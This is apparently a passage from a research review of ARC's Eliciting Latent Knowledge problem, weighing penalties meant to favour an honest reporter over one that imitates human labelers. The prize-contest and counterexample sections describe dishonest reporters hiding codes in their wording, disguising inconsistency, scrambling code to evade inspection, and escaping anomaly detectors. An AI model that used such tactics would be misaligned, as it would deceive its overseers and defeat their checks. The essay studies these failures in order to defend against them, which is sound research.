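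Lang and Forré show that developers don't need an exact model of the reviewer. They can use a broader model if it can represent all the values and ratings that the true one can, and if the feedback still determines the values within the broader model. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested the idea. It would work if a single linear translation turned the AI's features into the features people care about, and also turned the AI's estimate of what people believe into what they actually believe. This translation would have to exist, but the developers wouldn't have to find it.

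## Does a preference for simple models favour the honest reporter?

The impossibility theorem applies when, as far as the developers know, training could return any agent with a perfect score. A method that always returns the simplest such agent could avoid this result if someone showed that the honest reporter is simpler than every imitating reporter.

Theorists often measure the simplicity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Someone who chose each bit by coin toss would write a given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves that probability, so a program ten bits longer than another is about a thousand times less likely.

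A learner also has to fit the data. Under the minimum description length principle, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) sets out, the best model minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data once the model has helped to encode them. For a reporter trained on labels, that gives

total bits = bits to describe the reporter + sum over labels of −log₂(probability the reporter gave that label)

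A label to which the reporter gave a 50% chance adds one bit, and a label to which it gave a 100% chance adds nothing. If the honest and imitating reporters both give every label a 100% chance, the sum is zero for both, and the shorter reporter is preferred however many labels there are.

### What each reporter has to contain

ARC gives a reason to expect the honest reporter to be shorter. An imitating reporter needs a whole model of a person, including how the person's concepts relate and how the person infers from a video what happened. An honest reporter needs only a rule for finding each human concept inside the predictor, which has already done the reasoning.

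Overseers could widen this difference by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. To say where the diamond is, an honest reporter needs to translate only a few concepts, but an imitating reporter needs most of its model of a person, because almost anything a person knows could affect what they conclude from the video. ARC mentions two standard ways to favour simple reporters. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, and early stopping ends training before the network can fit anything complex.

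The argument looks much weaker if the predictor already models people, a worry Christiano raised in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose a predictor is given several days of video and forecasts whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Doing this well requires a lot of knowledge about people, which may also let the predictor forecast what the labeler will write. An imitating reporter can then output that forecast. An honest reporter still needs rules that connect the predictor's concepts to ordinary language, and Christiano suspected that much of what words mean can't be compressed.

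But an honest reporter might be able to reuse the predictor's knowledge of people too. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, considers this in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). A predictor that models people must contain a lot of information about language, and if the honest reporter can use it, the imitating reporter may have no advantage. Hubinger gives two cases where this could fail. The predictor might model people neuron by neuron, which would make the meanings of words hard to read off. Or it might model how people reason in words, including their mistakes, in which case the shortest way to reuse its knowledge of language would be to copy the mistakes as well.

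The imitating reporter could take fewer bits to describe than the honest one even when the predictor has no other need to model people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the imitating reporter needs a description of how a person pictures the world, while the honest reporter needs the translation c from the predictor's terms to the person's. If c is complicated enough, it takes more bits than the person's whole picture of the world. ARC built its later analysis around this case. Stopping a reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people wouldn't help if the reporter could build its own in fewer bits than an honest translation takes.

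So the comparison depends on several facts about the predictor:

| Fact about the predictor | Reporter it favours |
|---|---|
| Its concepts are close to human ones | Honest |
| Its concepts are far from human ones | Imitating |
| It already forecasts the labeler's answers | Imitating |
| It represents what words mean separately from people's mistakes | Honest |

### When translation grows and imitation doesn't

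ARC's counterexample to penalizing complexity is a predictor that keeps getting bigger. The imitating reporter stays about the same length because the labeler doesn't change, but the translation the honest reporter needs may get longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translation is fairly short. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields instead, each step away from solid objects may lengthen the translation, until eventually it is longer than a model of a person. This can happen even if every question is about the same kind of thing.

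ARC also makes this comparison in the Game of Life, where people see only the number of live cells in each large block. The honest reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object people talk about. A five-cell pattern that fits in a three-by-three square takes at most nine bits, while a pattern that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take up to a million bits. People know the object only by its cell count and how it moves, and a count of up to a million takes only 20 bits to write down. As objects grow, the honest reporter's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the description of what people know grows more slowly.

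The million-bit figure assumes a pattern with no regularity. A large object made of many copies of a small part would have a much shorter description. ARC also accepts that the physics example is unrealistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. ARC thinks the translation may already be quite complex for existing networks, but hasn't measured this. The counterexample shows that penalizing complexity can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't settle which reporter would be shorter for a real predictor.

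### Christiano's two heads

In 2021 Christiano proposed a way to remove the imitating reporter's advantage when the predictor already models people. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, the world model (the part of the network that works out what is going on) takes a trillion bits. Honest answering adds 10,000 bits to that, while imitation adds 1,000.

A learner that prefers short descriptions would choose the imitator, whose length is N + 1,000 bits, over the honest model, whose length is N + 10,000. The 9,000-bit difference is tiny next to N, but it makes the honest model 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely.

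Christiano starts by observing that the honest model describes language twice. Its translation rules describe how to use words correctly, and its world model contains people who mostly use words correctly. If the learner had the translation rules first, it could use them to work out much of what the people are like.

The proposed network has two outputs, or heads, that share one world model. The intended head gives the honest answer and the other predicts what the labeler would say. The learner chooses the network's contents in two stages:

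1. It chooses both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
2. It chooses the rest of the world model, keeping only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

The second stage saves bits because it rules out most of the options. Picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes ten bits. If we know the item must pass a test that only four of them pass, two bits are enough. The test saves eight bits because only one item in 256, or 2⁸, passes it.

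Here the test is whether the simulated labeler agrees with the honest head. Christiano supposes that a randomly chosen model of a person is as unlikely to use language correctly as a randomly chosen set of translation rules, so one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ passes. The total is then

first stage: N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000
second stage: N/2 − 10,000
**total: N + 1,000**

That is the same number of bits that imitation alone needs. A commenter thought that the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads, which would mean honesty needs 1,000 more bits than imitation. Christiano replied that the saving depends on how rare correct answers are among possible models of people, not on how easily a head can look up what those people say.

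This assumes that the two are equally rare, but random worlds might produce competent speakers more often than random translation rules produce correct translations. Agreement would then be less surprising and save fewer bits. Christiano's deliberately silly example is a learner that specifies the laws of physics from the Big Bang onwards and runs them until language evolves.

The trick doesn't depend on neural networks. Let a be the first-stage choices, b the second-stage choices, and G the event that the heads agree. If the learner keeps redrawing b until G holds, the probability of ending with a and b, when they pass the test, is

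p(a, b) / p(G given a)

Suppose a first stage with two imitating heads has a probability of 1 in 10, and one with an honest head and an imitating head has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Two copies of the same head always agree, so the test leaves the first option's probability unchanged. If only 1 in 100 models of people makes the honest and imitating heads agree, dividing by 1/100 raises the second option's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The same procedure could in principle look for the second-simplest solution to any problem, as long as that solution differs meaningfully from the simplest. For example, it could look for the second-simplest way to recognize a dog in a photograph.

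A plain preference for short programs could in theory be enough to find this compressed description. But each time someone asked the program a question, it would have to search for a model of people that makes the heads agree, which would be extremely slow. Christiano proposed doing this search during training instead, and he was fairly optimistic that alternating small updates to the two groups of weights would make it feasible.

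At best, the proposal makes the honest reporter as simple as the imitating one. A network could always make its heads agree by copying the honest head into the part of the world model that predicts people. That takes about 10,000 bits, so agreement can't save more than that. In the example, two imitating heads also need N + 1,000 bits, so a preference for simple models doesn't favour either pair.

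### Breaking the tie with two kinds of labels

To break the tie, Christiano suggested two labeling processes. In the simple one, a person answers the question, while in the complex one, people also use extra recordings, several witnesses and AI assistants to get the best answer they can. A small set of questions contains only cases where the simple process is right. A larger set adds some cases where the simple process is wrong and the complex one catches the mistake. The two heads have to agree on the small set, but the first head, whose answers the overseers will use, has to fit the large set.

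Better labels alone wouldn't be enough. If imitating the complex process takes 2,000 bits, that still beats 10,000 bits for honesty. With two heads, the possible pairs compare as follows:

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Imitates complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
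| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates complex process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000, by assumption | Over N + 1,000 |
| Imitates simple process | Any | – | – | Doesn't fit the large set |

The intended pair is simpler by up to 1,000 bits, the extra bits needed to imitate the complex process rather than the simple one. If both processes were equally easy to imitate, this advantage would disappear. Christiano hoped that AI assistants would make the complex process harder to imitate, because a model can't easily contain a simulation of another model its own size. But he worried that predicting the simple process might need similar tricks.

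The last assumption in the table is also doubtful. The complex process usually just confirms the simple one, so Christiano expected their agreement to save few bits. If it saved more than 1,000 bits, the learner could prefer a first head that imitates the complex process. The small set must also be rich enough to determine correct language use in general. Christiano called the assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and thought few of the proposal's details were likely to hold up.

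### Objections to the two heads

One commenter asked how a learner could "spend bits", since gradient descent moves through the space of weights in small steps and never picks a program from a list. The commenter also couldn't see how the proposal could add distances between weights to quantities measured in bits. Another reader answered the second question by pointing to weight decay. Penalizing the squared size of the weights is equivalent to assuming that they come from a bell curve, so a distance in weight space corresponds to a number of bits.

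But a squared penalty creates a problem of its own, which Hubinger calls bit-splitting. Moving a weight by 2 in one stage gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while moving it by 1 in each of two stages gives 1² + 1² = 2. The penalty is therefore lowest when every change is split evenly between the stages, but the proposal needs language in the first stage and people in the second. If the penalty were proportional to the size of the change, it would be 2 either way. Hubinger suggests networks that can grow as needed, with a penalty proportional to their size.

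A harder problem is that a model could save bits with tests other than agreement. Hubinger replaces the second head with one that runs a yes-or-no test that the model specifies, and the learner keeps only world models that pass. An imitating model could test whether its world model is logically consistent, or whether it predicts the second half of every training video from the first half. Few world models pass the second test, so it saves an enormous number of bits.

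The honest model could add the same test to its own. But a world model that predicts the videos so well probably contains people who use language correctly, so also requiring the heads to agree saves almost no further complexity. The full complexity of the honest model's translation rules then counts against it. Hubinger thought this was probably fatal to the original proposal.

His patch checks agreement on all possible inputs, so that a test can't exploit the training videos. But people can't answer every possible question, and forcing an honest head to agree with them where they are wrong would make it dishonest, so the patch checks agreement only on questions that the modelled people understand. This fails if the modelled people understand nothing, a problem Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". The heads then never have to agree, so nearly every world model passes and the test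 saves nothing. Hubinger thought this was essentially fatal to the patched version. Checking agreement on basic facts about the world might help, if someone could define those facts briefly without referring to what people understand.

The model might also change its description of people to make agreement easier. For example, specifying how someone would answer questions after living for a million years is complicated. A model in which people never choose to live that long doesn't need to specify those answers, and it still fits every label. Christiano proposed preventing the agreement test from adjusting the honest head, and through it the model's description of the world. Hubinger's version of this roughly doubles the complexity penalty on the trick, which may not be enough.

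A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that honest answering is well defined for open questions. Someone who asks how to design a chair could get thousands of true answers, and choosing a useful one requires knowing what the person cares about. An honest head might therefore have to predict the labeler in order to pick the same answer. Christiano replied that training should penalize only answers that are clearly wrong, and that people could build advice on top of honest answers to narrower questions. His reply limits the proposal to questions like whether the diamond is in the room, which are the ones ARC cares about.

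### Using the reporter to describe the predictor

ARC applied the same idea to the honest reporter's translation rules. A rule might be that the diamond is in the room if the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Such a rule works only for predictors built in a particular way, so it contains information about the predictor. An imitating reporter uses only the predicted video and would work with many predictors. ARC therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. The bits that specify the honest reporter would then also help to describe the predictor, so in the best case the two together might take little more space than the predictor alone.

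An imitating reporter can get around this penalty by memorizing a description of the right predictor. It spot-checks the predictor it is attached to and outputs nonsense if anything differs from the description, so it works with only one predictor. The description is short if the predictor is simple, and even an enormous predictor can be simple, for example if all its atoms follow the same few laws. ARC expects the problem to remain even if a useful predictor has to describe people in detail and so can't be simple, because an imitating reporter describes the people just as well as an honest one does, though ARC doesn't regard the question as settled.

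The honest reporter might also be compressible. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. The reporter could leave out the exact arrangement of quarks that makes a diamond and include only a description of diamonds as rare, hard, sparkly and from the Earth's mantle. It would then search the predictor for something that matches. A few facts might be enough to find diamonds this way, while an imitating reporter would need everything people know about them. But the imitating reporter's answers match those facts too, so the search has to exclude them, and ARC doesn't know whether any short description does that.

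### Do real networks prefer short descriptions?

Neural networks seem to favour simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers chose a network's weights at random and recorded which yes-or-no function the network computed. The probability of each function roughly followed 2^(−K), where K was the function's complexity as estimated by a compression algorithm. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews similar findings, including one that networks pushed into a more chaotic regime favour simple functions less and generalize worse.

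Whether a preference for simple models favours honesty depends on how simplicity is measured. *Solomonoff induction* points out that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias. Imitation is very short in a programming language with a built-in command for "what would the labeler say?", and honesty is very short in one with a built-in command for "what does the predictor represent here?". A program written in one language can be run in another by adding an interpreter of fixed length, but the interpreter could easily take thousands of bits, which could reverse a difference of 9,000 bits.

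Weight decay does have a theoretical link to program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same block of computation repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed precision. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function. Musat proves that, as K grows, the smallest possible penalty on the weights of a network that computes the function approaches a constant multiple of

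K / log₂ K

The result applies to the squared penalty that ARC suggests for reporters. But it is about the best possible weights, which ordinary training may not find. Musat's preliminary work suggests the link is unlikely to hold for all weights that fit the data.

The theorem is also too coarse for Christiano's example, because it shows only that the ratio of the two quantities approaches 1. When N is a trillion, N + 10,000 and N + 1,000 differ by less than one part in 100 million, so the theorem doesn't show which model needs smaller weights. The relative difference would be much larger if overseers froze the predictor and penalized only the reporter, but Musat's theorem doesn't cover a reporter that can read another network.

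Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real training behaves like compression. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's shape gave the answer, and its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. In some versions, a small watermark was very informative to a network that had memorized many patterns.

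Their theory predicts when a network will switch from one clue to another. Suppose that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits on each label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter total description up to 2,500 labels, and the shape rule does after that. With still more data, the watermark can become worth memorizing, although it fails when new patterns appear. The networks switched clues in the same order as an ideal compressor.

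These switches happen because one clue predicts the labels better than another. The honest and imitating reporters predict correct labels equally well, so on this theory more of the same data will never cause a switch between them (and mistaken labels would favour imitation). The experiment supports the idea that training trades length against accuracy, but it doesn't include two rules that are equally accurate throughout training, as the two reporters are.

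Even the general explanation of how simplicity relates to generalization is incomplete. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that classical description-length theory assumes each setting of a model's weights gives different predictions, which is false for neural networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys the recent accounts and finds that they define simplicity for individual models without proving that simpler ones generalize better. It also cites evidence that a common type of network has a bias that suits classifying images well but learning from tables of data poorly. That bias might suit reading another network's beliefs either well or poorly.

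None of these works compares an honest reporter with an imitating one. Researchers could do so in a test case where they knew both the predictor's belief and the labeler's answer for every question, including those the labeler gets wrong. They could train one reporter on the beliefs and another on the labeler's answers, and estimate how many bits each had to learn. Marty and colleagues estimate the description length of image classifiers from how training progresses. The result might depend heavily on the network each reporter is trained from. A network trained on a great deal of human writing may need very few bits to predict what a person would say, and perhaps also very few to say what is true.

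## Can penalties on computation or inconsistency favour the honest reporter?

A reporter with a short description may still take a long time to run. So even if the imitating reporter has the shorter description, overseers might be able to separate the two by how they work. They could look at how much computation a reporter does, which parts of the predictor it reads, or whether its answers about different situations fit together. In the methods that ARC considered, training minimizes

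error on the labels + λ × penalty

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters fit correct labels perfectly, so whichever has the smaller penalty gets the lower total, however small λ is.

### Charging for computation

To answer even one question, the imitating reporter has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video. If the honest reporter can look up the predictor's own conclusion in fewer steps, a penalty on computation time favours honesty.

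But the honest reporter may need more computation to look things up as the predictor grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that imitation takes 10⁹ steps whatever the predictor's size, because the labeler doesn't change. If the honest reporter reads 1% of the predictor's variables and spends ten steps on each, it takes 0.1 × N steps for a predictor with N variables.

| Variables in the predictor | Steps for honesty | Steps for imitation | Cheaper reporter |
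|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | Honest |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | Imitating |

Honest reporting takes less computation only when the predictor has fewer than 10¹⁰ variables. Overseers who tried a computation penalty on small predictors would see it work, but it could fail on a larger one.

The result depends on the 1% figure. If the honest reporter needed a million variables however large the predictor was, it would take 10⁷ steps and always be the faster reporter. In ARC's Game of Life example, the honest reporter has to check every cell of an object's pattern, so its computation grows with the size of the objects people ask about. ARC expects the computation needed to infer what people would conclude from their block counts to grow more slowly.

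The assumption that imitation takes a fixed amount of computation is also doubtful, since an imitator that draws a person's hardest inferences as well as possible could use almost any amount. A larger predictor also gives an honest reporter more finished inferences to reuse. But, as with the labels from a month-long investigation, nobody has shown how to choose training questions that turn this into an advantage for honesty.

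### Charging for late variables

The predictor computes its forecast of the video last. An honest reporter doesn't need that forecast, because the predictor computes the variables that represent the diamond earlier. ARC therefore considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation the predictor does to produce the variables that the reporter reads. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that works. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

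Suppose the predictor simulates an hour in the vault minute by minute. At minute 20 a robber takes the diamond from behind a screen that shows a picture of it, and at minute 50 the screen tears. The honest reporter can answer "gone" once the simulation reaches minute 20, but the imitating reporter needs the simulation to reach minute 50, because its answer depends on whether anyone will notice the theft.

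In ARC's counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera at minute 5 so that it shows an undisturbed diamond for the rest of the hour, then steals the diamond at minute 20. At minute 5, what people will believe is already settled, but whether the diamond will be stolen is not. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it has good evidence either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This rule makes no mistakes on the training clips, where people are always right. If it allows an earlier answer on even a few of them, it uses less computation on average than honest reporting. The vault may then choose plans that involve early tampering, because this reporter will call them safe.

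Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize contest looked for other ways to use the same difference. Some penalized the reporter for the number of variables it reads. Others trained a second model to reconstruct the video from those variables, and penalized the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. The early tamperer also defeats these methods if the reporter can choose which variables to read, because a few variables may determine what people will believe before they determine what is true.

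If the overseers choose in advance which variables a reporter can read, an honest reporter may not have the ones it needs. For example, a predictor that keeps a list of sentences about the world might store the one about the diamond in a different place each time. Giving many reporters random selections of variables doesn't clearly help either. If imitation needs far fewer variables than honest reporting, almost any selection large enough for an honest reporter is also large enough for an imitator.

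But the reporter that stops early, like the imitator of the month-long investigation, contains an honest translation as well as its dishonest shortcut. ARC hoped to separate the two with imitative generalization, which searches for notes that people can use to answer questions. People would answer with as little computation as possible, under the same penalty. The best notes might then include both the translation and the shortcut, and people could later use the translation alone. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that its penalties could be improved enough to make a typical bad reporter contain the translation.

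### Reporters that work with only one predictor

ARC's penalty on reporters that work with many predictors assumes that honest translation rules are specific to one predictor. Nobody can count all the predictors a reporter works with, so ARC proposed a search instead. It starts from the real predictor and looks for a simpler one whose predicted videos still make the reporter's answers seem plausible to people. The more the search can simplify the predictor, the larger the penalty. The search might remove everything the predictor knows about hidden events without making an imitating reporter's answers implausible, but removing that knowledge should ruin an honest reporter's answers.

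The plausibility check has to be fairly demanding. Otherwise the search could choose a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen, since "the diamond is safe" is a plausible answer for an uneventful video. ARC suggests also checking the probability that the predictor and reporter together assign to one event given another.

The penalty would work if it took more bits to tie an imitator to one predictor than to translate honestly. This assumption fails when the predictor is simple to describe, because the imitator can memorize it and answer nonsense if a spot check finds any difference. Two entrants in the prize contest tried to rule out this reporter by also penalizing any reporter that would work with many predictors after a small change. Here, the small change is deleting the spot check.

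The judges replied that the reporter's program might be scrambled so that nobody can find the spot check. Many cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so that reading its code teaches you almost nothing you couldn't learn by running it. If imitation is much simpler and faster than honest translation, it can remain so even after scrambling. The judges gave the same reply to entrants who wanted to penalize a reporter if its internal computation helped another model predict people. This counterexample shows that a scrambled imitator could exist, but gives little reason to think that ordinary training would find one.

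### Comparing answers to different questions

An imitating reporter's answers may look reasonable individually but form a strange pattern together. Suppose two almost identical clips both contain tampering, but a person could spot it in only one. A reporter that describes tampering only in that clip is probably reporting what people can see.

In a subtler example from ARC, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. The plans in question normally give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some of these plans repeatedly access one part of the computer's memory. The predictor knows that this corrupts the camera's data and raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the memory access but think it makes no difference.

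For plans with the memory access, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear safe about half the time. A person who sees it there considers two explanations, tampering and a successful defence, and finds them equally likely. The two reporters therefore give these answers across many such plans:

| | Honest reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | About 25% |
| Vault stopped the robber | 1% | About 25% |
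| Both | About 0.5% | Well under 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The imitating reporter almost never says that tampering and a successful defence both happened, because either one is enough to explain the video. Its answers therefore make the two events look negatively correlated, though nothing in the vault makes them so. Overseers could penalize this pattern without knowing what the memory access does. The two events might be related in a real vault, but ARC expects imitation to make them look more negatively correlated than they are whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will appear safe.

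Checks like this could make it hard for a dishonest reporter to avoid a penalty. To keep the penalty low, its answers have to be consistent with its answers to other questions, and it can't tell which ones the overseers will compare. ARC points to a result in complexity theory about a checker with little computing power that questions provers with unlimited computing power. The checker can verify far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two must give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked.

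But a reporter could learn to look consistent. It could start with a person's conclusions, find the pairs of events that would look like rivals if it imitated that person, and adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It might overcorrect and so appear more consistent than an honest reporter. To adjust in the right direction, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, and running the whole predictor many times to do this would take a lot of computation. ARC suggests that it could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the labeler's model and the intermediate model were twice the size of the labeler's, the reporter could run the intermediate model a million times with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

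ARC suspects that a dishonest reporter can always find some way to look consistent, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People often have to choose between several consistent stories, and they do so partly by preferring simple ones. However, ARC calls its argument "very far from watertight" and thinks some consistency check might still let an honest reporter use much less computation than a dishonest one.

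### What the prize contest added

The Alignment Research Center ran the contest in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the Center had listed so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. The judges then described how each winning family of proposals might still fail.

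One family of proposals rewarded reporters for giving different answers when the observations were the same, since an imitating reporter's answers depend only on the observations. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a person would consider possible. Its answer would then have nothing to do with where the diamond is. The best of these proposals received honourable mentions.

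Random answers would be useless, so a more popular family of proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI forecast what happens next or guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. Overseers can make this harder by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent, but the reporter could still encode information in invented details that nothing contradicts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon (the judges' example). Overseers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, there are many relevant details that the video doesn't settle, including whether anyone tampered at all. The judges thought that assuming this kind of cheating was more pessimistic than their earlier assumptions, so they gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only in this way.

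Sam Marks proposed penalizing abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might take one second to go up in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The tenth theft is almost identical to the ninth, so an honest reporter gives the same answer, but an imitating reporter switches from "gone" to "safe". The penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. That measure fails if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but may reflect a large change in the world.

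Other proposals relied on more elaborate training:

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the predictor's state into a summary that can answer questions but can't reconstruct the video | Imitation needs the video | The shortest summary may be a list of what people would conclude, mistakes included |
| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, rerun its later steps, and check the other answers | Honest answers should change together in a sensible way | The reporter detects the alteration and gives the answers people would expect in the altered case |
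| Train reporters for a series of gradually better predictors, and penalize large changes between them | The first reporter may be honest, and small updates may keep the later ones honest | A predictor may start to represent the world in a second way, which imitation covers more cheaply |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Even concealed thefts have correct labels | The simulations may be too unrealistic, and honesty in them may not carry over to the real world |
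| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Honest reporters should agree with one another | Imitators of the same labeler agree too |

The proposal to train a series of reporters is similar to a hope the judges had often heard from machine learning researchers, that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because switching to dishonesty would take a larger update. In the judges' counterexample, the predictor averages forecasts from an old and a new way of representing the world, and at first gives the new one very little weight. To stay honest, the reporter immediately needs a complete second set of translation rules, even though they barely affect its answers yet. Training may therefore produce a reporter that is honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitates the labeler on the rest.

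Most submissions explored ideas that the Center had already considered. This is some evidence that the obvious penalties all fail in the worst case, though the same people invented the counterexamples and judged the entries.

### Making the predictor rely on honest translation

Overseers could also try to build a predictor that forecasts better when its reporter is honest, instead of penalizing dishonest reporters. The forum post *ELK Proposal* describes one such design. Partway through its work, the predictor passes its conclusions to an encoder, which translates them into a person's concepts. A fixed model of the person's thinking reasons about them for a while, and a decoder passes the results back to the predictor. When someone asks a question, the encoder translates the predictor's final conclusions in the same way, and a reporter reads the answer from the model of the person.

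The hope is that the person's reasoning will be most useful when it starts from an accurate description of the situation. If the encoder passed on only what a person would conclude from the predicted video, it would already have done the person's reasoning, so the predictor would gain nothing from the exchange.

An encoder might still translate honestly while the predictor is working, then switch to imitation when it is time to answer questions. The design therefore randomly varies when the exchange happens and how much of the thinking the model of the person does. It also sometimes lets that model keep reasoning before the reporter reads the answer, which makes it hard for the encoder to detect which kind of exchange it is in.

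Hubinger found a counterexample that the post accepts as definite. The encoder could supply the model of the person with the footage that imaginary extra cameras would have recorded. This footage contains real information that would help with prediction, and it would lead to correct answers on every training question. But some thefts would have fooled the imaginary cameras too, and the reporter would then say the diamond was safe even though the predictor knew it was gone.

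The contest judges thought of a stranger way to exploit such a design. The encoder could describe a made-up room containing a computer, where what happens next depends on the computer's output. The model of the person would then do whatever calculation the predictor needed, and its beliefs would have almost no connection to the real vault. Another reader, Leo Gao, pointed out that the resources needed for honest translation probably grow with the predictor while those needed to simulate a person stay fixed, which is the same problem that defeats a penalty on computation time.

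These counterexamples all challenge the assumption that an honest description is the best way to use the person's reasoning. The post gives a 90% probability that every simple design has counterexamples.

### The forecasts and what followed

When the ARC report appeared in December 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. The report was hopeful overall. Several penalties seemed to deal with the simplest imitating reporters, and ARC was no longer sure that the problem contained any fundamental difficulty. It was most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers are consistent because they expose relationships inside the predictor, for instance that a diamond in the room at minute 10 is usually still there at minute 11, whereas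 an imitator looks for stories that people would find consistent.

In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a new approach based on this interest in reasons. Overseers collect clips in which they know the diamond is safe, and look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera. They then test whether that explanation applies to a new plan. Normally the picture stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber chose a good fake. The usual explanation then fails, so the overseers could reject the plan without being told what had happened.

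This approach still uses only labels people can produce, and nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts. But it needs a precise definition of an explanation, a test of whether an explanation applies to a new case, and a way to find explanations. The Center thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible.

Researchers have tried simpler versions that flag unusual internal activity without a full explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested many such detectors on language models deliberately given odd behaviour. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not others. That may be good enough when little is at stake, but it would not protect a diamond from a planner searching for whatever the detector misses.

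According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, nobody has yet turned the original idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the Center has mostly set it aside for now. It is first trying to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing the network's weights instead of running it on examples. For one simple kind of network, the Center has a method that, averaged over possible weights, is more efficient than running the network on random inputs. It also plans to study networks during training, partly because a trained network could in principle be scrambled like the imitators in the prize contest.

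In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the Alignment Research Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He puts the chance that explanations are practical to find below 50%, and says the Center can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. The 10% has a deadline and concerns what one organization will achieve, so it isn't a revision of his earlier 50%. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, became sceptical of its agenda after just over a year there, and the Center recommends his critique to its readers.

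The 25% forecast does not seem to have come true. The Center changed its approach within a year, but it replaced the search for a penalty with a search for explanations that is still unfinished four years later. The 50% forecast remains open, since nobody has published a method that survives every counterexample or proved that no such method exists.

Even good explanations might not be enough. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes asking for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate should rise when an AI system starts trying to take over, unless it does so in a way that an investigation wouldn't reveal. To cover that case, overseers would need a way to ask about the causes of their observations as well as the observations themselves. In the vault, they would have to ask whether the diamond is there, not whether investigators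 would find something that looks like it. Christiano expects explanations to help with this, but says the Center hasn't spent much time on it recently because finding explanations at all is probably harder.

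## Do models trained on easy questions answer hard ones honestly?

ARC's counterexamples show what training could produce, but not how often it does. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which a language model learns from correct labels on easy questions and then answers harder ones. The researchers have to know the correct answers to the harder questions to score the model, which limits what the experiments can show. A reporter that predicts what a well-informed person would say might score as well as an honest one.

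### From third-grade science to college

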